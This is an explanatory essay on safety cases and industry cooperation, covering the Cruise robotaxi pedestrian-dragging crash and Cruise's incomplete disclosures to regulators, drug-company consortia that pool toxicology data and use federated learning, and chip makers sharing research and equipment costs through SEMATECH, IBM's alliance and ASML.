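A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer starts with a broad claim, for example that its cars are acceptably safe on public roads, and divides it into narrower claims until it can support each one with a test result, a design document or a training record. This structure makes it easier to see which claims lack evidence.

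Uber ATG published a framework for such an argument in 2020. Two years earlier, one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators blamed the crash partly on the division's inadequate safety culture. Aurora published its own framework in August 2021, seven months after completing the takeover. Both frameworks divide the main claim into the same five parts: the vehicle or its developer must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Uber ATG's head of safety, Nat Beuse, later led safety at Aurora.

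The framework therefore carried over, at least in structure. Its supporting evidence was harder to reuse, because Uber had been developing cars and Aurora was starting with trucks, which take longer to stop and spend most of their time on motorways. Still, the merger preserved a way of working that Uber had built after a death, and that might have been lost if the programme had simply closed.

Argo's closure scattered its staff. Farley planned to hire "several hundred" of its roughly 2,000 employees to improve BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, and VW also worked with Argo on job offers. Salesky and Rander founded a self-driving truck company, Stack AV, in 2023. Safety specialists presumably took their knowledge to all these companies. But much of Argo's safety work was about supervising a car that would one day drive alone, whereas BlueCruise relies on ordinary motorists to watch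 the road, so even if Ford kept every document, it had less use for them. There is no sign that Ford or VW adopted an Argo safety framework the way Aurora adopted Uber's.

A safety practice seems more likely to survive a deal when the buyer continues the same project and hires the people who ran it, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

### The Cruise crash

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their robotaxi services. San Francisco's emergency services had already complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads. A week after the decision, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire engine and the two collided. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the number of cars Cruise could run. Cruise kept expanding within the limit and planned to launch in Los Angeles and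 other cities, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

At 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in central San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light changed, both cars set off across the junction. A woman was crossing the road on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked in front of the Cruise car, which accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would leave its lane in time. She did, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane.

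The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the lane of the Cruise car, which is travelling at 18.4 mph |
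| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car moved again because its software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Just before the collision, its laser sensors had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this.

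The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before a mismatch between its wheel speeds caused it to brake. One of its rear wheels stopped on her legs. Her feet and lower legs had been in view of a side camera the whole time. She survived with severe injuries.

Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that the car had just enough room to stop if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Arithmetic supports Koopman's conclusion. The car was about 6.5 metres away when she landed, and hard braking from 18.4 mph takes a little over 4 metres, so the software had slightly more than a quarter of a second to react. It took about half a second. Koopman also says the car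 should not have sped up towards a person on a crossing, because this left it less time to stop later.

Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have made the second movement without checking.

### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident at the meetings and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from clearly seeing the car drag the woman, and no one from Cruise told them about the dragging. Some of the employees giving the briefings had not watched the full video.

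San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the dragging and asked about it, but they had no power over Cruise's permits. The state and federal officials with that power did not ask about the dragging. Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet", according to the company's investigation, which Koopman quotes. Journalists saw a shorter clip that left out the dragging.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but its written reports of 3 and 11 October omitted the dragging. The company's investigators noted that a paralegal had prepared both reports with little supervision. Koopman's longer study, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), adds that the deputy general counsel and the communications director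 had approved a draft with the same omission, so the paralegal's inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

The DMV watched the full video at a meeting on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what had gone wrong with the disclosures. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Managers had been so focused on correcting early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision that they neglected everything else. At 1:06 am Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, had made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman, though Quinn Emanuel found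 no evidence that regulators saw it.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. But ten months later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because Cruise's summary of the law firm's findings limits the conclusion about intent to the spoken briefings, and the criminal charge concerned a written report. However, Quinn Emanuel worked for the companies it was investigating and did not interview any regulators, so its more favorable finding deserves less weight than the admission.

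Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and agreed to a three-year deferred prosecution, under which prosecutors could revive the charge if the company broke the terms. It also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In its CPUC case, Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine and offered $75,000, as Fortune (2024) reported. It settled for $112,500.

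These fines total about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of what GM spent on Cruise. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than any fine did. Vogt left, and nine more people followed in December, including leaders from the legal and safety teams. The company also cut 24% of its workforce. It created a chief safety officer post, and GM sent its own managers to help run the legal and government affairs teams.

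### Was Cruise in too much of a hurry?

Neither commissioned report can establish whether pressure to spend less or move faster caused the crash, because Exponent did not review Cruise's safety culture and Quinn Emanuel left the review of the company's safety processes to engineers. The evidence must come from other sources, and it differs for the three decisions that mattered most.

Haste probably explains why nobody was in the car. A safety driver would very likely have prevented the dragging, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* attributes the removal of safety drivers to "business and publicity interests". That is an inference, but an anonymous letter sent to the CPUC in 2022 made a similar claim. The writer, claiming to work for Cruise, said that employees generally did not believe the service was ready and that they were afraid to admit it "because of expectations from leadership and investors",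 as quoted by InsideEVs. The Wall Street Journal could not confirm that the writer worked there, Smart Cities Dive noted. Cruise replied that 94% of about 2,000 employees in an internal survey agreed that safety was a top priority, though employees could agree with that and still think the cars were not ready.

Craig Glidden, one of the executives who took over Cruise after the crash, acknowledged to interviewers that the company had been "really moving fast and other competitors were not", in an article carried by The Star (2024). Company insiders also blamed a culture under Vogt that put speed ahead of safety, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Slashdot.

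City officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic, and Koopman suggests that Cruise may have responded by programming its cars to pull over after a side impact. If so, engineers fixed a frequent and visible problem in a way that made a rare one much worse. Haste might explain why nobody caught the flaw in testing, but a slower company facing the same complaints could have written the same rule.

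Cruise's silence with regulators is easier to connect to its expansion plans. It decided not to pause its fleet after the crash, and Vogt called the event an "extremely rare" edge case, citing the company's overall record. Cruise claimed more than five million miles without a previous pedestrian injury, a tiny distance compared with RAND's 11 billion. The company was about to launch in several cities and had much to lose from more bad publicity, so managers withheld facts from the press. But the law firm's description of confused meetings and unprepared staff is also believable, and both explanations can be true.

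Cruise was under pressure to be first, but there was little sign that it was short of money. GM was putting more into Cruise in the year before the crash and announced substantial cuts to its spending only afterwards, in November 2023. Waymo faced the same competition in the same city at the same time, yet it expanded more cautiously, as Parker, Guerrero and Melendez (2025) recount in *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*. Cruise's managers therefore chose to hurry rather than being forced to by competition, and GM, which owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company, let Cruise run largely independently until after the crash.

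Membership of the consortium did not slow Cruise down either. AVSC published its guidance on monitoring cars after deployment ten weeks before the crash, and its guidance on remote assistance eight weeks after the crash. On 11 October, the day Cruise filed its second incomplete report with NHTSA, AVSC began a series of articles on its members' safety work, starting with Cruise and GM.

Other developers had good reason to want Cruise to be careful. They feared that its troubles would bring stricter rules for all of them, according to the same New York Times reporting. By then Waymo and Cruise had belonged to the same safety consortium for most of a year, but membership gave Waymo no right to inspect Cruise's test results or to object when Cruise removed its safety drivers.

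## Drug companies that pool safety data

Some drug companies have gone further than the self-driving consortium by sharing test results with their rivals. Drug development is expensive, and the cost keeps rising.

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, put the average cost of bringing a new drug to market at $2.6 billion. They surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs and included spending on compounds that failed. The companies' own spending came to $1.4 billion per approved drug. The rest is the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, assumed to be 10.5% a year. At that rate, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million.

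The total cost had grown by 8.5% a year above inflation since the same group's previous study, fast enough to double about every eight and a half years. This is cost escalation rather than a cost overrun, so companies had time to plan for it.

Public accounts for 63 drugs that American regulators approved between 2009 and 2018 give a mean cost of $1.3 billion, much lower than DiMasi and colleagues' estimate of $2.8 billion in the same 2018 dollars. Companies that publish their spending drug by drug tend to be small and may run cheaper programmes, whereas DiMasi and colleagues surveyed large ones. The lower estimate also uses an approval rate of 13.8% for drugs entering human trials, while an older estimate of that rate was 9.6%. Because the cost per approved drug includes spending on failures, $10 million of early trial spending on each drug becomes $72 million per approved drug at the higher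 rate and $104 million at the lower one.

The public accounts probably miss some early laboratory work, because companies often don't assign it to a particular drug. Allowing for this raises the median from $985 million to as much as $1.6 billion. But the larger estimate relies on confidential figures that no outsider has verified.

Failed drugs account for a large part of development costs under every estimation method. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the direct cost of a successful drug at $173 million. Including failed drugs raised the estimate to $516 million, and adding the cost of capital raised it to $879 million. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* gives a median of $193 million without failed projects and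 $708 million with them. A company would save a great deal if it could recognize a few years earlier that a drug would fail.

### Why toxicology is easier to share

Drugs that fail in the later stages of development usually do so because they don't work or are toxic. Companies guard their evidence on whether a drug works, since rivals could use it to learn which disease mechanisms and molecules look promising. Sharing a better test for kidney damage reveals much less. Few doctors choose a drug based on how its maker tests for kidney damage in rats, so a company loses little if its competitors use the same test.

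Better tests can also rescue drugs. When a drug has harmed animals' kidneys, regulators often keep human doses well below the harmful level, because the standard blood test is poor at detecting kidney injury. Blank and Thompson (2016), both reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), note in *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission* that this limit can stop a company from testing doses high enough to work. With a more sensitive test, the company could raise the dose and stop at the first sign of kidney injury.

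Toxicity results for a company's own compounds are more sensitive than test methods, because the results are of little use unless the company also shares the chemical structures. Companies often refuse to share their compound libraries even when the compounds have failed, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review. Drug companies have therefore needed different arrangements for sharing methods and sharing data.

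### Seven kidney markers

The Critical Path Institute, an American non-profit, brings drug companies together in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC) to improve safety tests. The consortium's first major success involved biomarkers, measurable signs of what is happening in the body. The standard biomarkers for kidney damage are creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly. The consortium wanted regulators to accept proteins in urine as more reliable biomarkers of this damage.

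Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results* describes how researchers at Merck and Novartis identified and tested new markers in their own laboratories, then gave their findings to the other members of their consortium. The consortium considered 22 markers, found too little data on many, and put forward seven. From June 2007, it submitted the evidence to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency in a single application. It was the first group of drug companies to jointly propose new safety tests to the two agencies.

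The evidence came from rats that laboratories dosed for up to three weeks with either a compound known to damage kidneys or one that does not. Researchers measured the markers and compared them with the damage pathologists saw in kidney tissue under a microscope. Novartis contributed 19 studies, Merck 20 and the FDA four.

The consortium compared markers by their area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rat with kidney damage has a higher marker reading than a randomly chosen rat without it. A useless marker scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives Novartis's results, from the European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009). Glomeruli are the kidney's filters, and tubules recover useful substances from the filtered fluid.

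| Marker | Damage to tubules (135 rats with damage, about 600 without) | Damage to glomeruli (41 rats with damage, 698 without) |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (standard) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Blood urea nitrogen (standard) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | – |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | – |
| Total protein | – | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | – | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | – | 0.90 |

Creatinine was barely better than chance at detecting damage to the glomeruli, while cystatin C correctly distinguished a rat with the damage from one without it nine times out of ten. Merck supplied the data for the other two markers, albumin and trefoil factor 3.

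The companies did less cross-checking than a joint application might suggest. All three laboratories measured KIM-1, but the data for each of the other six markers came from a single company. Blank, De Felice and colleagues (2009) point out in *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* that only two of the kidney-damaging drugs, cisplatin and gentamicin, were tested in all three laboratories. Both were already on the market, so testing them revealed nothing about the companies' unreleased products.

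The FDA's reviewers also wanted pathologists to judge the tissue without knowing which treatment each rat had received, since that knowledge can influence what they see. European reviewers added that the pathologists had examined only one slice of one kidney per animal, and that the data didn't show whether the markers fell again as the kidneys recovered.

Both agencies accepted all seven markers in 2008 as an optional addition to the standard tests for detecting sudden drug-induced kidney injury in rats. They left human use to case-by-case decisions. Janet Woodcock of the FDA hoped the markers would lead to earlier detection in people and, eventually, to approval of more powerful drugs, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008).

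A second consortium, run by the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), won acceptance for further kidney data in 2010. HESI's own history, *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, reports that the markers have become routine throughout the industry. If so, they became a safety norm without any regulator requiring them, though HESI has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

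### From rats to people

Getting a kidney test accepted for human trials took another ten years. In July 2015 the PSTC and the Biomarkers Consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health asked the FDA and its European counterpart to accept a combined score from six urine markers. Three of them, KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C, were among the original seven.

A laboratory first adjusts each marker for how concentrated the urine is, and then divides the result by the person's reading before treatment. If the six ratios are *f*₁ to *f*₆, the person's score is their geometric mean,

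(*f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄ × *f*₅ × *f*₆)^(1/6).

Researchers then average the scores across everyone who received the same dose. Averaging can hide a strong signal. If one marker rises eightfold and the others don't change, the person's score is only 1.41. Blank and Thompson therefore advised companies to watch the individual markers as well.

The evidence in people was limited. The consortium measured normal variation in 76 healthy volunteers at one site and analysed urine from 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. Thirteen of the patients had kidney injury after receiving cisplatin, 22 had received it without apparent injury, and four had surgery without it. The score did not differ substantially between the three groups and was outside the healthy range for the patients as a whole even before treatment, so it could not distinguish injured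 patients from uninjured ones.

Blank and Thompson recommended accepting the score anyway, but for an even narrower purpose than the consortium had requested. The consortium wanted to call it a measure of kidney injury, but the reviewers would accept only that a high score shows that a group of healthy volunteers differs from normal, which should prompt further investigation. They thought the risk was small because trials would keep using the standard tests, and they expected more use of the score to produce better data.

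The FDA approved the score in 2018 for early trials in healthy volunteers. It was the first safety biomarker the agency had qualified for human trials, according to BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018). Doctors still could not rely on it to monitor an individual patient.

### eTOX and the neutral host

The kidney project mostly used known poisons, but the European project eTOX asked companies for their toxicology reports on their own compounds, which were more private. Thirteen companies took part from 2010 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* explains that many of the reports were on paper or in scanned files that even their owners struggled to search.

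No company wanted to hand its files to a competitor, so they gave them to Lhasa Limited, a British charity that already had experience of holding confidential chemical data. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* calls Lhasa the "honest broker". It sorted the contents of the database into three classes:

- Anyone could see public data.
- All project members could see shared data that the owner did not consider confidential.
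- Only the owner and Lhasa could see confidential data. Scientists who wanted to build models with it had to sign a secrecy agreement with the owner.

With a neutral host, a company could contribute without first deciding how much to trust each rival. It could put a report in the strictest class and relax the restriction later. But this also meant that eTOX members had no right to see their competitors' most sensitive results.

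The companies wanted to use the database to predict toxicity. A scientist with a new compound could look up similar ones and see which organs they had harmed, or train a computer model on the whole collection. According to the project's 2014 account, companies had contributed more than 4,000 studies. Most such studies never become public, so the number is good evidence of sharing, but it doesn't measure how much the predictions improved.

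A successor, eTRANSAFE, has shared more than 10,000 studies. In November 2025, *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* described an extension in which companies explored pooling the raw toxicity data they normally use to train their private models. Pooling is expected to make predictions for unfamiliar molecules more reliable, because several companies' compounds cover more kinds of chemistry than one company's.

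### MELLODDY and the hidden data

In MELLODDY, a three-year project that ended in 2022, ten drug companies trained a shared model without handing their data to anyone. They trained it to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, including tests for toxicity. They used federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project worked.

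1. Each company put its data in its own cloud account, after removing the names of the tests.
2. The companies trained a common part of the model, the "trunk", together. Each also had a private part, the "head", that turned the trunk's output into predictions for its own tests.
3. After each round of training, every company encrypted its proposed changes to the trunk and sent them to a central server.
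4. The server added the changes together and returned the total, and each company updated its copy of the trunk.

The encryption was essential because someone who saw a single company's changes could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether it had trained on a particular compound. To hide their changes, the companies added random numbers that cancelled out in the total. If one company's change is 5 and another's is 3, they might add 20 and −20 and send 25 and −17, which still add up to 8. A further number, known only to the companies, kept the server from reading the total.

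Through the one remaining leak, a member could sometimes tell that a company in the group had used a compound, but not which company. If one company left, the others could compare the results before and after and trace the compound to it. To prevent this, all ten had to take part in every round. An outside security firm audited the system, and at least three companies had to review any later change to its code.

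The secrecy also made it hard to measure how much each company contributed, which again left room for free-riding. Oldenhof and colleagues were less worried about sabotage, because a company that fed in false data would probably harm its own model most.

The companies trained models on more than 2.6 billion data points covering over 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (2022). All ten got better models than they could build alone. The shared models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating how active they were. They could also make confident predictions for about 10% more of the chemical range. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives 12% for that last figure and calls the improvements modest.

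The first two gains may be smaller than "modest" suggests. The figures measure how much of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one the shared model closed. The companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 at classification, so a 4% gain would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71, and a 2% gain would raise an estimation score of 0.35 to about 0.36. Gains were markedly larger than average on safety panels and on tests of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less each time.

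The computing for the final year cost about $1.2 million, excluding staff time. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing one drug. Even a small improvement could pay for itself if it kept a few bad compounds out of human trials, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, by April 2026 five companies were running a federated learning pilot called FAITE for drugs such as antibodies. Eli Lilly lets others use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. Lilly owns the models, but a third party hosts the platform. Smaller companies may accept the exchange because they have few other ways to get such models.

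### What helped companies share

Outside review mattered most for the kidney markers. In 2004, the FDA and the European agency had set up a process for reviewing such evidence jointly, so companies knew a successful test would help them with both agencies. The regulators could also reject weak claims, and they did narrow them. The self-driving consortium AVSC had no comparable check on whether its recommendations worked. MELLODDY did not need a regulator because companies used its models privately, to decide which molecules to make and test.

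Each project also had a host that did not sell competing drugs, and a task narrow enough to define in advance. PSTC members could agree on how to recognise kidney damage in a rat without agreeing on how much kidney damage a patient should risk for a cancer drug.

*eTRANSAFE* lists cheaper drug development among the reasons for sharing data in eTOX, along with better knowledge of how well animal tests predict harm in people. But public money supported both European projects, so they can't show whether rising costs alone would have led companies to share data. None of the three arrangements required companies to merge or give up a competing drug.

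### Did patients become safer?

The kidney studies tested detection in rats and measured normal variation in volunteers, eTOX counted studies, and MELLODDY scored predictions. None of these results measures harm to patients. MELLODDY's official report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, calls better prediction the most realistic short-term proxy for more efficient drug discovery, which is a different goal from patient safety.

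The closest to a patient-level result comes from HESI's work on torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm that some drugs cause. HESI studied which laboratory and animal tests predict it, and the results supported an international testing guideline. According to HESI's history, unexpected cases from approved drugs have since been "largely eliminated". That would be a major benefit, but the claim comes from the organisation that did the work and relies on comparing the periods before and after the guideline. Doctors and regulators had also become more alert to the problem, which could explain part of the fall in cases.

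A fairer evaluation of the kidney markers would compare injuries in trials that used them with injuries in similar trials that did not. Even that comparison might understate their value, because companies can use a more sensitive test to try higher doses. The drugs could then be more effective while the number of kidney injuries stays the same.

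## Chip makers that share research and equipment costs

Chip makers have shared much larger expenses than drug companies, which shared tests and predictions but still paid for their own drugs. Chip makers share these expenses because each generation of chips costs more to develop than the last and needs a more expensive factory. The industry names its generations, or nodes, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer node. Only seven companies attempted the 32/28 nm node, according to the trade site SemiAccurate, and most of them joined alliances to share the cost. By 2018 only three were still developing the newest nodes.

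### SEMATECH

Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of semiconductors in 1985. Two years later, American companies founded a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense paid about half of the $200 million annual budget because American weapons depended on advanced chips.

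Irwin and Klenow (1996) explain in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that SEMATECH members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Because of these limits, a company with chip sales of $20 million would have paid 5%, and one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Many small companies said they could not afford to join. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for six months to two and a half years. This involved much closer contact than most of the ventures Majewski studied.

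SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, on building a factory and testing production methods there. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened those suppliers' survival. Chip makers need to show suppliers their secret designs and test prototype machines early. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH warned in *A Report to Congress* that such close relations were harder with foreign firms.

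SEMATECH moved money from its own factory to its suppliers. By 1991, about 48% of its budget paid for outside research, mainly contracts to improve equipment and materials, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had stopped developing production processes and was giving cash to equipment companies. One of its largest investments was $75 million in GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, but GCA closed anyway, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*.

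SEMATECH's original goal was for American firms to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected them to match Japan in equipment by then, but Japanese factories still got more working chips from each batch. The American industry did recover, partly because of SEMATECH and partly because of a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

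Some of the benefit came from members talking to one another. They told GAO that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same manufacturing problems.

### What SEMATECH did to research budgets

Irwin and Klenow estimated how SEMATECH membership changed companies' research spending. They used accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American firms, including six members, to compare research spending as a share of sales. The raw averages suggest that membership restrained this spending. Members' share rose from 10.5% before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' share rose from 7.4% to 11.3%.

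But many non-members were new companies, which often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each firm's age, its usual research spending, its spending the year before and industry-wide conditions each year. They estimated that SEMATECH membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, even when dues counted as research.

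The SEMATECH members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991 and spent 10.6% of that on research. If SEMATECH cut this share by 1.4 points, they would have spent 12% without it, or about $300 million more. Irwin and Klenow think members saved this money by no longer duplicating each other's work. If so, they had a good reason to cooperate even without a subsidy.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the estimate. When they reran the original data, a published cut of 1.04 points shrank to 0.01, although another of 1.53 held up. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. They added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates remained very uncertain. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending "somewhat". They also disputed the explanation, because a fall in spending could reflect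 weaker competition, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model with small spillovers.

Members' later behaviour is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. After federal funding ended in 1996, they paid more than they had during the subsidy. In 1999 SEMATECH became International SEMATECH, with five foreign companies among its 13 members.

### IBM's alliance and GlobalFoundries

IBM and its partners shared work that was closer to a finished product. In 2003 IBM, Infineon of Germany and Chartered of Singapore agreed to develop manufacturing processes together. Each company would provide engineers, license its technology to the others and pay part of the cost. Samsung joined later. In 2007 the partners extended the work to 32 nm chips and included the American company Freescale (Infineon, 2007). They wanted to share costs to compete with Intel, according to ITPro's *ARM teams with IBM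 on chips*.

IBM, Chartered and Samsung also coordinated their factories under the name Common Platform. A customer could design a chip once and have any of the three make it, according to a company announcement carried by PresseBox. GlobalFoundries bought Chartered and took its place, and later took over IBM's chip factories.

Chip makers that shared research still had to pay to build factories. GlobalFoundries had one advanced plant, which could process 60,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month. Suppose a new node costs $3 billion to develop and a company wants to recover that over three years. GlobalFoundries could process 2.16 million wafers in that time, so development would add about $1,390 to the cost of each. For a competitor with three such plants, it would add about $460.

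In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process, a few months before it was due to prepare customers' first chips. Its technology chief, Gary Patton, told Shilov and Cutress (*GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, 2018) that the reasons were financial and not technical. The company's sales had grown from $4.1 billion in 2013 to $6.2 billion in 2017, but it was still unprofitable. Competing at the newest nodes would have required another $10 billion to $15 billion from its owner, the Abu Dhabi investment fund Mubadala.

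Mubadala had already spent more than $20 billion on GlobalFoundries over ten years. Like Ford at Argo, it seems to have judged the next payment on its own merits. GlobalFoundries also dropped its research on 5 nm and 3 nm chips, and planned to leave IBM's research alliance at the end of the year unless it found another use for the work.

GlobalFoundries' departure left Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC at the leading edge, as IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reported. This fits Sutton's account of concentration. The alliance may have kept GlobalFoundries competing for longer, but it could not give the company enough customers to fill a second large factory.

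Later alliances have tried to preserve or create alternatives to TSMC. Rapidus, which eight Japanese firms founded in 2022, could not quickly invent a 2 nm manufacturing process by itself, so it is developing one with IBM's help. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, which was losing money and needed cash and customers. The following month Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop products with it.

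### Three rivals pay one supplier

In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung all invested in ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. ASML was developing machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength can print finer patterns. It was also developing machines for wafers 450 mm across, instead of the usual 300 mm, so that factories could make more chips at once.

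ASML (2012) announced Intel's investment in July. TSMC joined next, and in a statement from ASML, one of its executives called "escalating wafer manufacturing cost" one of the biggest challenges in making smaller circuits. Samsung joined last, in August. The table combines the three announcements. Intel's share payment and TSMC's research payment are calculated from totals in ASML (2012).

| Company | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Promised for research over five years |
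|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | About €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | About €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

ASML passed the money from the shares on to its other shareholders, so only the research payments helped to fund new machines. Two-thirds of Intel's research money was for 450 mm wafers, which the industry later abandoned, and only €277 million was for EUV.

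The investors received no exclusive rights to the results, which ASML promised to make available to every chip maker, and their shares carried no vote except in unusual circumstances. A company could therefore have waited for its competitors to pay. The shares reduced this free-rider problem because an investor would also profit when ASML sold machines to the investor's rivals. The three companies were also so large that getting better machines sooner could be worth the expense even if every chip maker benefited.

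The arrangement let competitors share a cost without revealing their production methods to each other, since each dealt with ASML separately. ASML's role resembles that of the neutral hosts that held drug companies' toxicity data, except that ASML sells the result for a profit.

### Relying on the same machine

ASML became the only manufacturer of EUV machines, so the remaining producers of advanced chips all depend on it. Suppose a supplier has a 5% chance each year of a long stoppage, such as one caused by a fire. If a chip maker can buy from any of three suppliers whose stoppages are unrelated, the chance that all three stop in the same year is about 1 in 8,000. With a single supplier, the chance of losing supply is 1 in 20.

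Three suppliers would have more stoppages in total, with a 14% chance that at least one fails in a given year, but the others could keep delivering. Real suppliers also share some risks, such as a common source of lenses, so this calculation overstates the benefit of having three.

If every factory uses the same machine or chemical, a design fault in it would expose them all to the same hazard, and there would be no competitor with a safer record to make the fault apparent. But a correction by the supplier would also reach every factory. Rules are also easier to enforce when there is only one supplier. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China by refusing to let ASML export them, without needing the agreement of any chip maker.

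Chip makers could reduce the risk of depending on ASML by paying for a second supplier, but that supplier would have to repeat years of expensive development and then share the market with ASML. The high costs that brought the three investors together also make it hard for them to stop relying on ASML.

### Miscarriages in chip factories

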